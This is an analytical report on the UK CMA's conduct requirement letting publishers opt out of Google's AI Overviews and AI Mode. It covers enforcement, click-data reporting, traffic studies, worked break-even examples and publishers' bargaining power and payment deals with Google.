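Google objected that the reporting duties across the CMA's proposed conduct requirements were burdensome and disproportionate, and warned that they could divert resources from innovation and investment in the UK. It wanted to show compliance through internal processes and governance instead. The CMA kept six-monthly reports for the first year, after which they become annual if the CMA is generally satisfied.

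Under that compromise, most of the scrutiny takes place while Google is building the controls. A fault introduced in the summer of 2027 might therefore not appear in a report until July 2028, unless the nominated officer or a publisher raised it sooner.

### Fines and other remedies

If an investigation confirms a breach, the CMA can fine Google. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* caps a fixed fine at 10% of a firm's turnover, or 10% of the whole group's turnover if the firm belongs to a group. Google's cap is therefore based on the turnover of the whole group under its parent company, Alphabet, not just its search business in Britain.

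For a group with an annual turnover of £300 billion, the maximum penalty would be £30 billion. The CMA can set any amount up to that limit that it considers appropriate, so the maximum is a poor guide to what Google would pay for a minor fault.

A fine for breaking a conduct requirement must be a single fixed amount. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table* shows that daily fines become available later, if the CMA issues an enforcement order telling Google to correct a breach and Google disobeys. The CMA could then fine Google up to 5% of its daily worldwide turnover for each day, or about £41 million a day for the same £300 billion group. The threat of daily fines may matter more to a publisher whose pages still appear in AI answers, because the total fine would grow until Google fixed the problem.

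If Google complies fully and publishers are still no better off, fines won't help, and the CMA would have to change the rule or add another. In July, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told a House of Lords committee that the regulator would monitor both Google's compliance and how the rule worked for publishers in practice. She said the CMA was ready to propose further measures if the rule did not secure a fair exchange of value.

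### What Google must explain

Paragraph 6 of the rule requires Google to publish clear information on how it uses publishers' content for training and grounding, and on the effect and scope of each control. The CMA expects Google to keep this information up to date, ask publishers where it is unclear or incomplete, and act on their answers.

Google may leave out commercial details if publishing them might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. Under the CMA's notes, Google cannot withhold a fact merely because it might lead a publisher to opt out or because Google has never disclosed it before.

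This duty bears on several gaps in Google's documentation. A publisher deciding whether to opt out would want to know whether the exclusion applies abroad, whether it removes headlines from a Top Stories row inside an AI Overview, and whether an online shop's uploaded product details can still appear in AI answers. These questions all concern the effect or scope of a control, and Google would struggle to show that answering them would damage its business, particularly since publishers could find some of the answers by experiment. The duty is least certain to cover the question about other countries, because it is tied to answers shown in the UK.

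### Credit for sites that stay in

Most of the rule's protections help publishers opt out, but paragraph 8 covers publishers whose content remains in Google's AI search features. Google must take reasonable steps to credit that content clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach the source. It may balance this against the reader's experience, the design of the page and the diversity of sources. Google therefore does not have to link to every page used for an answer, and it and publishers could reasonably disagree about how many links are enough.

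Google must also explain how it chooses which sources to credit, how it checks that the credits are accurate, and how publishers can identify mistakes. It has to describe how it measures the factual accuracy of its answers and what it does about errors. Paragraph 8 does not set a minimum level of accuracy, and the CMA accepts that AI answers cannot always be right.

In their responses to the CMA, the Guardian Media Group and the press regulator Impress asked for a complaints process through which publishers could have wrong credits corrected. The CMA decided this would be too burdensome, since Google's index covers several billion websites and a significant fraction of them might complain. It thought users' ratings of AI answers might resolve some problems, and added that publishers can withdraw any content that Google keeps misattributing.

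From March 2027, page-level control will make it more practical for publishers to withdraw individual articles. Withdrawing an article removes an incorrect credit but does not get the publisher credited correctly.

### The European Commission's investigation

The French cooking site may gain a legal right to opt out in Lyon too. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses online content for AI. According to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July 2026, with replies due by 28 August, asking whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision.

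Their answers could determine the outcome of the case, Reuters reports. Google could face a fine if the Commission concludes that the opt-out does not resolve its competition concerns. The questionnaire also asked about changes to Google's search box that bring AI Overviews and AI Mode together. If the two merged further, the lack of separate switches would matter less, but a site that opted out would be leaving a larger part of Search.

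On 29 October, five French trade bodies for magazines, specialist titles, online news and other digital businesses added to the case by announcing a complaint to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google had launched in France on 22 July. They say Google uses their content "without any transparency or effective control being given to them", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

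By then the Search Console setting had been available in France for two months, so the groups evidently did not regard it as effective control. They have not published the complaint or their evidence, so it is hard to judge where they think the setting falls short. The investigation was still open at the end of October. It could end in binding changes to Google's conduct or a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. The CMA is following the case and has said it will consider developments abroad when it reviews how well its own rule works.

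## What opting out does to traffic, and the data for judging it

A site that opts out of Google's AI features loses visits from links in AI answers, but may regain some of them through its ordinary listings. Part of the data site owners need to judge whether they gain or lose traffic overall is click figures, which Google withheld from them until 1 December 2026, six months after it began testing the opt-out.

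### The report Google launched without clicks

Google introduced the opt-out setting in June 2026 together with a generative AI performance report in Search Console, which had a separate version for Discover. Site owners could see how often their pages appeared in AI features and which ones appeared, broken down by country, date and, for Search, device, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026).

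Google counts these impressions differently depending on the view, according to its help page, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. The main chart counts by property, so an AI Overview with links to three of a newspaper's articles adds one impression. The table of pages counts each article separately, so the same Overview adds three. If a reader then clicks one link, the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) is 100% by the first method and 33% by the second. An owner comparing rates over time therefore has to use the same view each time.

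At launch, the report did not include click data. A recipe site could learn that AI answers had shown its links 50,000 times in a month, but not whether those links had brought 50 visitors or 1,000. Google still recommended the report to site owners who were considering opting out, as a way to get an idea of how it might affect their traffic.

Site owners could not work out the missing clicks from their other data either. Google confirmed in June 2025 that its overall Search totals included clicks and impressions from AI Mode, but it did not report them separately, according to PPC Land's *google finally gives search console its own generative ai visibility reports*. The totals still include AI features, so adding the AI report to the main Search report would count the same visits twice.

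### What paragraph 7 requires

Under paragraph 7 of the Publisher Conduct Requirement, Google must give publishers clear and detailed figures on how people engage with their content in its AI search features. The CMA expects impressions, clicks and click-through rate, reported separately from the rest of Search. The duty took effect on 3 December 2026.

On 1 December, Google added clicks and click-through rates to its AI data for sites worldwide. A month earlier, it still had nothing to announce about further AI data, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. Sanchez (2026), who works for a US marketing agency, writes in *Search Console AI Clicks* that the new figures go back about three months.

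Google also began sorting the searches behind AI impressions into topics, which it calls query groups. Publishers had asked for information about queries during the CMA's consultation, but the regulator did not require Google to provide it. Google does not list individual searches because it says so many are unique that revealing them would compromise privacy, Schwartz reports. Publishers have to read the new figures in Search Console or export them by hand because Google has not added them to the API that other software uses to collect Search Console data, according to Wilson-Beales.

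The CMA also wants publishers to be able to judge the value of AI clicks. It expects Google to label referrals so that publishers can see in their own analytics whether a visitor came from an AI feature or another part of Search. A newspaper might find that 1,000 visits from AI answers produce five subscriptions, compared with ten from the same number of visits from ordinary results.

Google objected that most publishers could already assess the quality of their traffic by combining Search Console with their own analytics. The CMA disagreed. It expected Google to provide labels rather than a quality score, because it thought publishers would trust their own measurements more and labels would be easier for Google. The additions Schwartz lists for 1 December do not include these labels, so it is unclear whether Google met this expectation by the deadline.

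### Why AI Overviews and AI Mode share one set of figures

More than a dozen respondents to the consultation, including the BBC, the Financial Times and the travel site Skyscanner, wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some argued that people use the two features differently and that each sends a different amount of traffic to websites. With separate data, publishers could adapt their content and commercial plans to each.

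Google argued that the features were merging. It also told the CMA that separate figures would fluctuate too much to compare over time, and that combined figures would give publishers a steadier view of their performance. The CMA redacted Google's explanation of what would cause the fluctuations, so outsiders cannot assess it.

The regulator concluded that combined data would be enough for publishers to use the controls effectively. This makes sense for deciding whether to opt out, because the setting removes a site from both features at once, but combined data is less helpful for understanding why traffic has changed. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,000 users which found that AI Mode sends websites fewer clicks. If readers move from AI Overviews to AI Mode, a publisher's combined click-through rate could fall even if the rate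 within each feature stays the same.

### What the first click figures show

Google had been making claims about AI clicks for months before it released the data. In July, Google executive Nick Fox put them at billions a week. Southern (2026) noted in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that outsiders could not check this number. The December announcement, Loew's *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (2026), repeated the claim and added that 50% of sites with daily AI impressions have a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall, which means the other half do not.

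Early reports from individual sites are mixed. Sanchez compared click-through rates for five small businesses and found that all five had higher rates in AI features than in Search overall. A portable storage company had a rate of 1.2% in AI features and 0.25% in Search overall. At a vehicle registration service, the rates were 2.8% and 1.45%, and AI features supplied about half of its clicks from Google. But Sanchez compared only clients with enough AI traffic, and none of the five was a publisher.

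In an equally informal sample, Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, found that most sites had lower click-through rates in AI features than in Search overall. AI impressions in Search had risen on every site, while click-through rates had fallen on most. The type of business may explain some of the difference from Sanchez's results. An AI answer can tell people when the clocks go back, so they don't need to visit a newspaper's site, but anyone who needs a storage unit still has to contact a company.

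A high click-through rate also doesn't show that AI answers benefit a site, since some of those readers might have come through an ordinary listing anyway. Wilson-Beales therefore suggests treating AI clicks as the traffic "exposed" by an opt-out, rather than the traffic a site would lose. For news publishers, the number of AI clicks is itself uncertain because Google has not clarified whether it includes clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview.

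### Studies of searches with and without AI Overviews

The strongest evidence on how AI Overviews affect clicks comes from a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University. They compared searches with and without the summaries among 1,065 people in the United States using Chrome on desktop computers. When an Overview appeared, people made 39.8% fewer clicks from ordinary results to websites, according to *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*, a review of the evidence by the marketing agency TechWyse. Searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%.

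Because the experiment was randomised, differences between the people or their searches are unlikely to explain the result. The 39.8% applies only to searches that produced an Overview, so the effect on a publisher's total search traffic would be smaller. The experiment also did not cover phones, where an Overview takes up more of the screen.

Participants reported no measurable improvement in search quality or in how easily they found information. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that regulators now have the evidence that was missing in September 2025, when Judge Mehta declined to make Google offer publishers an opt-out from its AI products. Mehta had heard no testimony from publishers. Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but the experiment does provide some of the missing evidence.

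Most other studies are observational. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, estimated in February 2026 that an AI Overview was associated with a 58% lower click-through rate for the top-ranked page. The Overview may not have caused all of that difference, because Google shows Overviews more often for some kinds of search than others, and people might click less on those searches even without a summary.

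Figures from Seer Interactive, another marketing agency, show how much this can matter. In January 2025, ordinary results had a click-through rate of 2.8% on searches without an Overview, according to Seer's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), and 3.2% on searches with one, according to Seer figures quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). It is more likely that the two groups contained different kinds of search than that Overviews increased clicks.

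The gap then changed quickly:

| Month | Without an Overview | With an Overview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 14% higher |
| December 2025 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 59% lower |
| February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 37% lower |

People's habits probably did not change that much in two months. Google may have changed when it shows Overviews or how it displays links, or Seer's mix of searches may have shifted. Search Engine Roundtable also noticed that Seer's new chart showed a rate of 1.8% for July 2025, but remembered an earlier figure of 0.57%. These studies found effects in the same direction as the experiment, but their exact percentages deserve less weight.

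Concern about lost clicks predates the opt-out. In a 2025 study of browsing behaviour, also observational, the Pew Research Center found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of results pages with an AI summary and 16% of those without one, according to TechWyse.

### Google's case against the traffic studies

Google rejected such findings in August 2025. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, it said total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. It also said it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the reader did not quickly return to Google. It accused outside researchers of using flawed methods and isolated examples, and of blaming AI for declines that began before the features launched.

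Google published no figures that could be used to check these claims. *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, a commentary on the post, also pointed out that Google claimed people were searching more than ever. If searches rise by 10% and clicks stay the same, the number of clicks per search falls by about 9%. Google's claim about total clicks can therefore be true even if Overviews reduce clicks on the searches where they appear. Newspapers' or recipe sites' share of clicks may also have shrunk, even if the total for the whole web was stable.

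Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids most of Google's objections, because a decline that began before AI Overviews would have affected both groups. They also tested the argument about quality: if Overviews mainly eliminated worthless visits, the remaining visits should look better on average. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that an update to the study found no measurable difference in how long people stayed, how often they left at once or how often they returned to Google. A small difference could still go undetected in a sample of about 1,000 people.

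### Why these studies don't measure an opt-out

The studies compare searches that show an AI Overview with searches that don't. When a single publisher opts out, the Overview usually stays on the page and still answers the question, so the publisher is unlikely to recover the 39.8% of clicks that Agarwal and Sen found missing from searches with an Overview.

As of early December 2026, the only detailed published case of a site opting out appears to be Shepard's test of one search-marketing publication. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of all its impressions in Google Search. The AI impressions fell to zero within an hour of the opt-out, much faster than the few days Google tells owners to expect. Shepard opted back in after 28 days, and the AI impressions returned almost as quickly.

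Google did not yet report AI clicks, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks when it was in the AI features with its total when it was out. AI links had an estimated click-through rate of 0.9% (range 0.7% to 1.1%), compared with about 0.4% for the site in Search overall. By this estimate, AI links supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google.

Shepard also found that ordinary listings got about 2% more clicks while the site was in AI answers, perhaps because readers trusted a name they had seen twice on the page. Southern appears to mention the same possible lift in reporting a test with the same 21% estimate. If the lift is real, opting out also reduced the site's ordinary clicks rather than increasing them.

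But the finding about ordinary listings is weak. At these rates, the site was getting only about 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, or 600 to 1,200 in 28 days. A 2% effect is about 12 to 24 clicks, and chance alone could easily move the 28-day total by 25 or more. The estimate for AI links is more reliable because it involves a much larger share of the clicks, and because Shepard switched the setting both off and on again. But the site had been optimised to get links in AI answers, so other sites may lose less by opting out.

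### A worked example for 100,000 searches

Opting out leaves a site's search traffic unchanged if its ordinary listings gain as many clicks as its AI links lose. The example below shows the calculation using published rates. The rates come from different sites and searches, so the result is not a forecast.

In 100,000 searches where Google shows an AI Overview that links to a publisher, with the publisher's ordinary listing below, the AI link would bring 900 visits at Shepard's estimated rate of 0.9%. The ordinary listing would bring 2,400 at Seer's February rate of 2.4%, for a total of 3,300 visits.

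If it opts out, it loses the 900 AI visits. To make up for them, its ordinary listing has to attract 3,300 clicks instead of 2,400. The click-through rate must therefore rise from 2.4% to 3.3%, an increase of more than a third, without any change in the page's rank.

Seer's 3.8% rate for searches without an Overview suggests an upper limit of 3,800 clicks for the ordinary listing if the Overview vanished, 1,400 more than before. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests a similar limit, since reversing a 39.8% fall would raise 2,400 clicks to about 3,990. Using Seer's figure, the publisher has to regain 900 of a possible 1,400 clicks, or 64%, while the Overview is still on the page.

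The break-even point depends heavily on how often people click the AI link. If the click rate were 0.2%, the publisher would lose 200 visits by opting out and would need to regain 14% of the possible 1,400 to break even. If the rate were above 1.4%, the publisher would lose visits overall even if opting out made the Overview disappear.

The value of each visit matters too. If labelled referrals showed that AI visitors were half as likely to subscribe as other visitors, the 900 AI visits would be worth 450 ordinary ones. The publisher would then break even at 2,850 ordinary clicks. AI visits could also be worth more than ordinary ones. Loew says nearly a third of clicks from AI features in Search take people to a site they haven't visited from Search in the past year, and a publisher looking for new readers might value those visits more.

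Publishers can now measure their own recovery rate by excluding one section of a site. Suppose a recipe site's cake pages get 1,000 AI clicks a month. The owner excludes them, and over the next month their total clicks from Google fall by 700 more than those of a similar section that was not excluded. Ordinary listings have replaced 300 of the 1,000 lost clicks, a recovery rate of 30%. The owner should save the AI figures before starting, because an excluded section no longer gets AI impressions or clicks.

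### Replaceable articles and exclusive reporting

The recovery rate should depend on how well Google can answer the question without the publisher. For an article on how to boil an egg, Google has thousands of other sources, so the Overview would be about as good after the site left. If one in ten of the people who used the AI link clicked the site's ordinary listing instead, the publisher would recover 90 clicks. It would then have 2,490 visits, about 25% fewer than before.

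If nobody else has published the investigation, though, Google may have too little material for a useful Overview, so some readers who would have stopped at the summary now click through to the article. These readers were not among the 900 who came from the AI link. If half of those 900 clicked the ordinary listing, along with 600 people who would otherwise have stopped at the summary, the publisher would get 3,450 visits, a gain of about 5%.

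| Situation | AI-link visits | Ordinary visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher stays in | 900 | 2,400 | 3,300 |
| Opts out with a replaceable article | 0 | 2,490 | 2,490 |
| Opts out and breaks even | 0 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Opts out with an exclusive report | 0 | 3,450 | 3,450 |
| Overview disappears | 0 | 3,800 | 3,800 |

The recovery figures in the second and fourth rows are assumptions because no published test has compared replaceable and exclusive articles. An exclusive may also keep its advantage only until other outlets rewrite the story, so a newspaper that opts out might gain readers in the morning and lose them by the evening.

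### If many publishers leave together

If many publishers opted out, Google could have too few sources for an Overview worth showing, which a single publisher's opt-out cannot cause. If the Overview disappeared, each publisher in the example would get 3,800 visits instead of 3,300.

Each publisher would nevertheless have a reason to stay in. Suppose several similar sites cover the same subject, and one of them stays when the others leave. Google can still write the Overview from that site's pages and has fewer other sites to link to. If the site's AI visits doubled to 1,800, it would get 4,200 visits in total:

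| | The other sites stay in | The other sites leave |
|---|---|---|
| This site stays in | 3,300 | 4,200 |
| This site leaves | 2,490 | 3,800 |

This site gets more visits by staying, whatever the others do. The same is true of every other site, so they all stay and get 3,300 visits each, although they would each get 3,800 if they all left. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The problem could weaken or vanish with different numbers. For example, if readers rarely clicked AI links even when only one site supplied them, that site would gain little by staying.

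The number of sites that would have to opt out to remove an Overview depends on how many other sources Google could use. If only two newspapers report on a town's courts, the Overview might disappear from searches about a local trial if both opted out. For a national election, Google could still use broadcasters, official results pages and foreign newspapers, so even a large group of British publishers might not make much difference. A company that owns several of the main sites on a subject can withdraw them all at once without trusting a competitor to do the same.

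Some respondents warned the CMA that publishers could feel unable to opt out in practice because AI Overviews are so prominent and readers increasingly rely on them. The rule gives competing sites the same choice wherever they are based, but this does not solve the collective-action problem, because sites can still choose to stay in and collect the links that others give up.

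## Who has opted out, and whether it helps publishers bargain

By early December 2026, no major publisher appeared to have announced opting out of Google's AI features. The CMA intended the opt-out partly to help publishers negotiate with Google, so their reluctance to use it could affect what Google pays them as well as how much traffic it sends them.

### Known opt-outs by December 2026

Google has not said how many publishers have opted out, and no survey of publishers' choices seems to have appeared. The only detailed public case is Shepard's search-marketing site, which opted out for a 28-day test and then opted back in.

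In November, Abu-Fadel quoted Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product site Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off". He said publishers did not want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it produced. Josh Muncke, who leads work on generative AI at The Economist Group, said his team had not yet tested the setting. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be on "the surfaces where users are". Neither ruled out leaving. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported that Reuters was also undecided in June, when the head of its digital business expected the company to evaluate the setting carefully and probably test it.

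Google released the click data on 1 December, four days after Black Friday. Dicker had expected publishers to avoid changing their visibility in Google around Black Friday because it is so important for sales. The low take-up before the release is therefore weak evidence of what publishers will do once they have studied the data.

Publishers have been more willing to refuse model training. Digiday reported that some large publishers were blocking Google-Extended, and according to a 2024 Google document, opt-outs had removed half of one training dataset. Blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a site's links from Search, which probably explains much of the difference.

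Google must tell the CMA in its compliance reports how many publishers use each control, but the public may never see the numbers. Stuart Forrest, a former audience director at the magazine publisher Bauer Media, fears that Google will cite low take-up as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. The numbers would not show whether publishers stayed because they were satisfied or because they were afraid to leave, so the CMA would also have to ask them, as the European Commission did in its July questionnaire.

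### How a right to leave could bring payment

The argument that the opt-out helps publishers bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. Before June, refusing was impractical for most publishers, so Google could get content for AI Overviews without paying for it. Now a publisher can refuse and keep its ordinary search listing. If Google wants the content back, it has a reason to offer money or more traffic.

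The threat works only if the publisher would be better off leaving and Google would be worse off without it. The following annual figures are invented:

| Publisher | Effect of leaving on the publisher | Effect on Google | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | Loses £60,000 | Loses almost nothing | Stays without payment |
| Local newspaper | Gains £20,000 | Loses £5,000 | Leaves |
| Product-testing magazine | Gains £20,000 | Loses £100,000 | Stays for a fee of £20,000 to £100,000 |

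Only the magazine can expect a deal with Google. The recipe site's threat to opt out is not credible, because opting out would mainly hurt the site itself. The newspaper would gain more by opting out than the £5,000 maximum Google would pay to keep it.

Letting publishers opt out by section could lead to more deals. Suppose the magazine also publishes general buying guides that attract many visitors from AI answers but that other sites could easily replace. If it had to withdraw everything, the traffic lost from the guides might cancel out the £20,000 gain. With a separate setting for each directory, it can leave the guides in, withhold its laboratory tests and charge for those alone. It could also sell the tests to another AI company, which might pay extra for material missing from Google's answers.

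Google could respond by offering publishers traffic instead of money. David Buttle of the publishers' coalition SPUR thinks Google's strategy is to send publishers just enough readers that they stay voluntarily, without offering them a different deal. Google says use of Preferred Sources, which lets people choose publishers they want to see more prominently, grew sevenfold in 2026. But Google had begun adding such features before it offered the opt-out, so the threat of withdrawal can't be the only reason for them.

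### Why Google may not need to pay

In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026), competition law researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that publishers cannot afford to carry out their threat to opt out, and call doing so "commercial self-sabotage". They cite figures from Seer Interactive in which publishers with a link in an AI Overview had almost three times the click-through rate from ordinary results of publishers without one.

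That comparison probably exaggerates how many clicks publishers lose by opting out. Google tends to link to pages that suit the query, and those pages might attract more clicks anyway. In Shepard's test, opting out barely changed the site's ordinary clicks. Cohen and Davies argue more convincingly that the opt-out addresses the wrong problem. AI Overviews keep readers on Google whichever publishers supply them.

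Google can also replace most publishers. Search Engine Land argues that if the travel company Expedia opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company. The Decoder notes that Google could also use Reddit, Wikipedia and forums, which often cite publishers. Google could therefore still use much of a newspaper's reporting after losing its pages.

Specialist publishers are harder to replace. Cohen and Davies warn that AI Overviews could become less accurate on niche subjects, where a few websites hold the best information. They see this as a harm to readers, but it would also give those websites bargaining power. Google might still decide that worse answers to rare questions would do its business little harm.

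Some in the industry want publishers to test their bargaining power soon. Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, reports on a panel held on 30 June. Eugene Huang, a co-founder of the AI company ProRata, warned there that publishers who waited 18 or 36 months might lose so much traffic that they would no longer dare to experiment. Huang had a commercial interest, because ProRata sponsored the panel and promises publishers a share of revenue based on their contribution to AI answers. Falling traffic could also make publishers more willing to experiment, because a publisher that gets few readers from Google has little to lose by leaving.

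Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail, who led the News Media Association until May, also thought publishers should look to use the opt-out. He expected the CMA's fair ranking rule to strengthen their position because he understood it to require Google to rank the most relevant publisher's page above the AI Overview. The rule does not require this, though such a requirement would make opting out much less harmful to publishers.

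### Google's deals with news publishers

Google already pays some publishers under a pilot programme for AI features in Google News. It announced the programme in December 2025 with partners including The Washington Post and The Guardian, and offered them promotion in AI-written article overviews in Google News and in Gemini, according to The Information. The Financial Times joined in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jon Slade, praised Google for "being prepared to listen and act", according to PPC Land.

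By August more than 200 publications worldwide had signed up. Ponsford (2026), in *The prisoner’s dilemma*, describes the terms offered to British publishers, mostly from unnamed sources because the contracts are secret:

- The deals run for two years.
- Publishers give Google access to their content for AI training, grounding and AI Mode.
- Publishers agree not to sue Google or disclose the terms.
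- Google presents the terms as take it or leave it.

The Guardian and the Financial Times each earn single-figure millions a year from their deals, according to Ponsford. One major publisher planned to sign after weighing the money against the traffic it was losing to AI Overviews, and noted that it could leave with 90 days' notice. Another was glad that Google was at least trying to establish a legal basis for using its work.

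Google, by contrast, says the payments cover enhanced rights to content, specialised delivery and experimental AI features. Digiday reports that Google told UK lawmakers it would pay for access but not for training, and that it would not treat AI Overviews as a use that requires payment.

Both accounts could be true if Google pays publishers for a package that includes training rights but is called something else. Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, a US trade body for online publishers, suspects this is happening. He thinks Google bundles the rights to avoid putting a price on content, because paying every publisher that price would greatly reduce its profit margins.

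These payments are weak evidence that the opt-out gives publishers leverage. The Guardian and the Financial Times joined the pilot before the setting existed, so Google was not responding to a threat to opt out through it. Kint compares the deals to News Showcase, a programme launched in 2020 that pays large British news groups £1 million or more a year. He regards both as responses to pressure from regulators. Another of Ponsford's sources said Google was "renting peace" and would stop paying once it no longer needed to.

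Both newspapers rely largely on readers for income, so leaving AI Overviews is less risky for them than for a site that depends on advertising. That fits the idea that Google pays publishers that can credibly threaten to leave, but two cases are too few to establish it.

### Whether a deal can prevent an opt-out

On 8 July, Press Gazette, a trade publication for British journalism, wrote under the headline of an article by Tobitt that new Google deals "mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing". In the article, Tobitt makes the narrower claim that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews, and links to a New York Post story from 26 June as the source.

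Under the narrower claim, a publisher can still opt out but loses the chance of a deal. Ponsford's August account suggests that publishers that sign are more tightly restricted. A publisher that has sold Google access for grounding and AI Mode would presumably break its contract by choosing "exclude" in Search Console. If every deal can be ended with 90 days' notice, the restriction is temporary, though leaving would not undo any training already done. No contract is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether publishers have promised their whole sites or only certain sections.

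The CMA's rule appears to let a publisher promise to stay in AI Overviews in exchange for payment, since Google may negotiate with publishers over the controls. Such deals are one way the opt-out is supposed to help publishers bargain.

The position is less clear if Google stops payments it already makes. The headline of PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* says publishers who refuse will lose fees. Kint says a publisher with Showcase income in its annual budget would probably have to lay off journalists if it lost that income. When Press Gazette asked whether AI deals were replacing Showcase, Google replied that it was still renewing Showcase agreements and had 2,800 participating publications. It did not disclose the terms of the AI deals.

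Under paragraph 9's ban on penalties, Google could probably still refuse to make a new payment to a publisher that opts out. Cancelling an existing payment because the publisher opted out looks more like a penalty, especially if the payment had nothing to do with AI. The CMA does not appear to have said publicly where it would draw the line.

The deals also make it harder for publishers to hold out together, because those that stay in can get paid as well as gaining the AI links that others give up. Ponsford warns that the deals could make the CMA's ruling largely irrelevant if most British publishers sign.

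Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years helping manage Google's publisher partnerships, wants publishers to block AI crawlers together and sell access through a shared system for a subscription fee. This would be easier with other AI companies than with Google, because few publishers can afford to block Googlebot.

### Opt-in consent

Forrest argues that an opt-in system would force Google to show publishers why they should take part. Cohen and Davies cite research showing that people tend to keep the default option, and they think small publishers would find it hardest to change. Two respondents to the CMA, Corint Media and Movement for an Open Web, argued that publishers had let Google crawl their sites to display and link to them in search results, but had never agreed to AI answers.

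Requiring Google to get publishers' consent would partly solve the collective-action problem, because Google would start with no content and would need many publishers to agree. But the first sites to join would get almost all the links in AI Overviews, which would tempt their competitors to follow. Publishers would negotiate from a better position, though Google might not pay them.

Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, has called the debate over opt-in and opt-out overblown because Google could in principle comply with either. The rule does allow both, but Google had an obvious reason to choose opt-out, which keeps publishers in by default. The best argument for opt-out is that small sites that want AI links but never open Search Console would disappear from AI answers under an opt-in system.

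### Mandatory payment

Independent publishers have the most to gain from payment that does not depend on bargaining, because few small sites could damage Google's answers by leaving. Kint says Google is offering its new AI deals to Showcase partners in the UK, so a site outside that programme may have nobody to negotiate with. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that publishers had lost traffic, readers and revenue because of AI Overviews.

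Cohen and Davies think regulators should at least make Google pay licence fees. In their example, a newspaper spends years investigating a politician. Whether or not it opts out, the newspaper pays for the reporting while Google summarises the findings and keeps many of the readers, so the newspaper has less reason to fund the next investigation. A fee would return some of the value of the reporting to whoever paid for it.

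They suggest learning from the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. But they acknowledge that Google's greater bargaining power undermined that right. To avoid the same result, someone other than Google would probably have to set the price or settle disputes over it, and decide what Google owes the newspaper when it uses only a rival's rewrite.

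Google argues against compulsory fees by saying that it trains its models mainly on publicly available web pages, which it considers fair use, and pays for content or delivery that crawling cannot provide. It can now add that publishers unhappy with this exchange can leave its AI features and stay in Search. But fair use is a US copyright doctrine, so it does not settle what Google owes publishers in Britain. The CMA left copyright to the government, which was still working on its policy in June.

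DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that the opt-out would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power. It promised to monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment and to propose further measures if needed, but did not say what level of payment or take-up would lead it to act.

### Why rivals face no such duty

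The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group, told the CMA that the rule risked creating two tiers of obligations, because Google would need effective consent to ground answers on publishers' work while other AI developers would have to follow only general copyright law. Google also complained that it would face heavier restrictions than its close rivals. Cohen and Davies add that if publishers withhold content only from Google, its models could improve more slowly than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

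The CMA answers that the rule deals with problems arising from Google's power in search. This argument is persuasive for grounding, because publishers can block OpenAI's crawlers without losing their place in Google's results, but they had no comparable way to refuse AI Overviews. It is less persuasive for training, because publishers could already block much of Google's training through Google-Extended without leaving Search.

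Compulsory payment would widen the difference if it applied only to Google. Ponsford reports that OpenAI typically signs a deal with one major publisher in each country and that Anthropic had signed none. Google could end up paying for articles that its competitors used for free, unless the government used copyright law to make them pay too.
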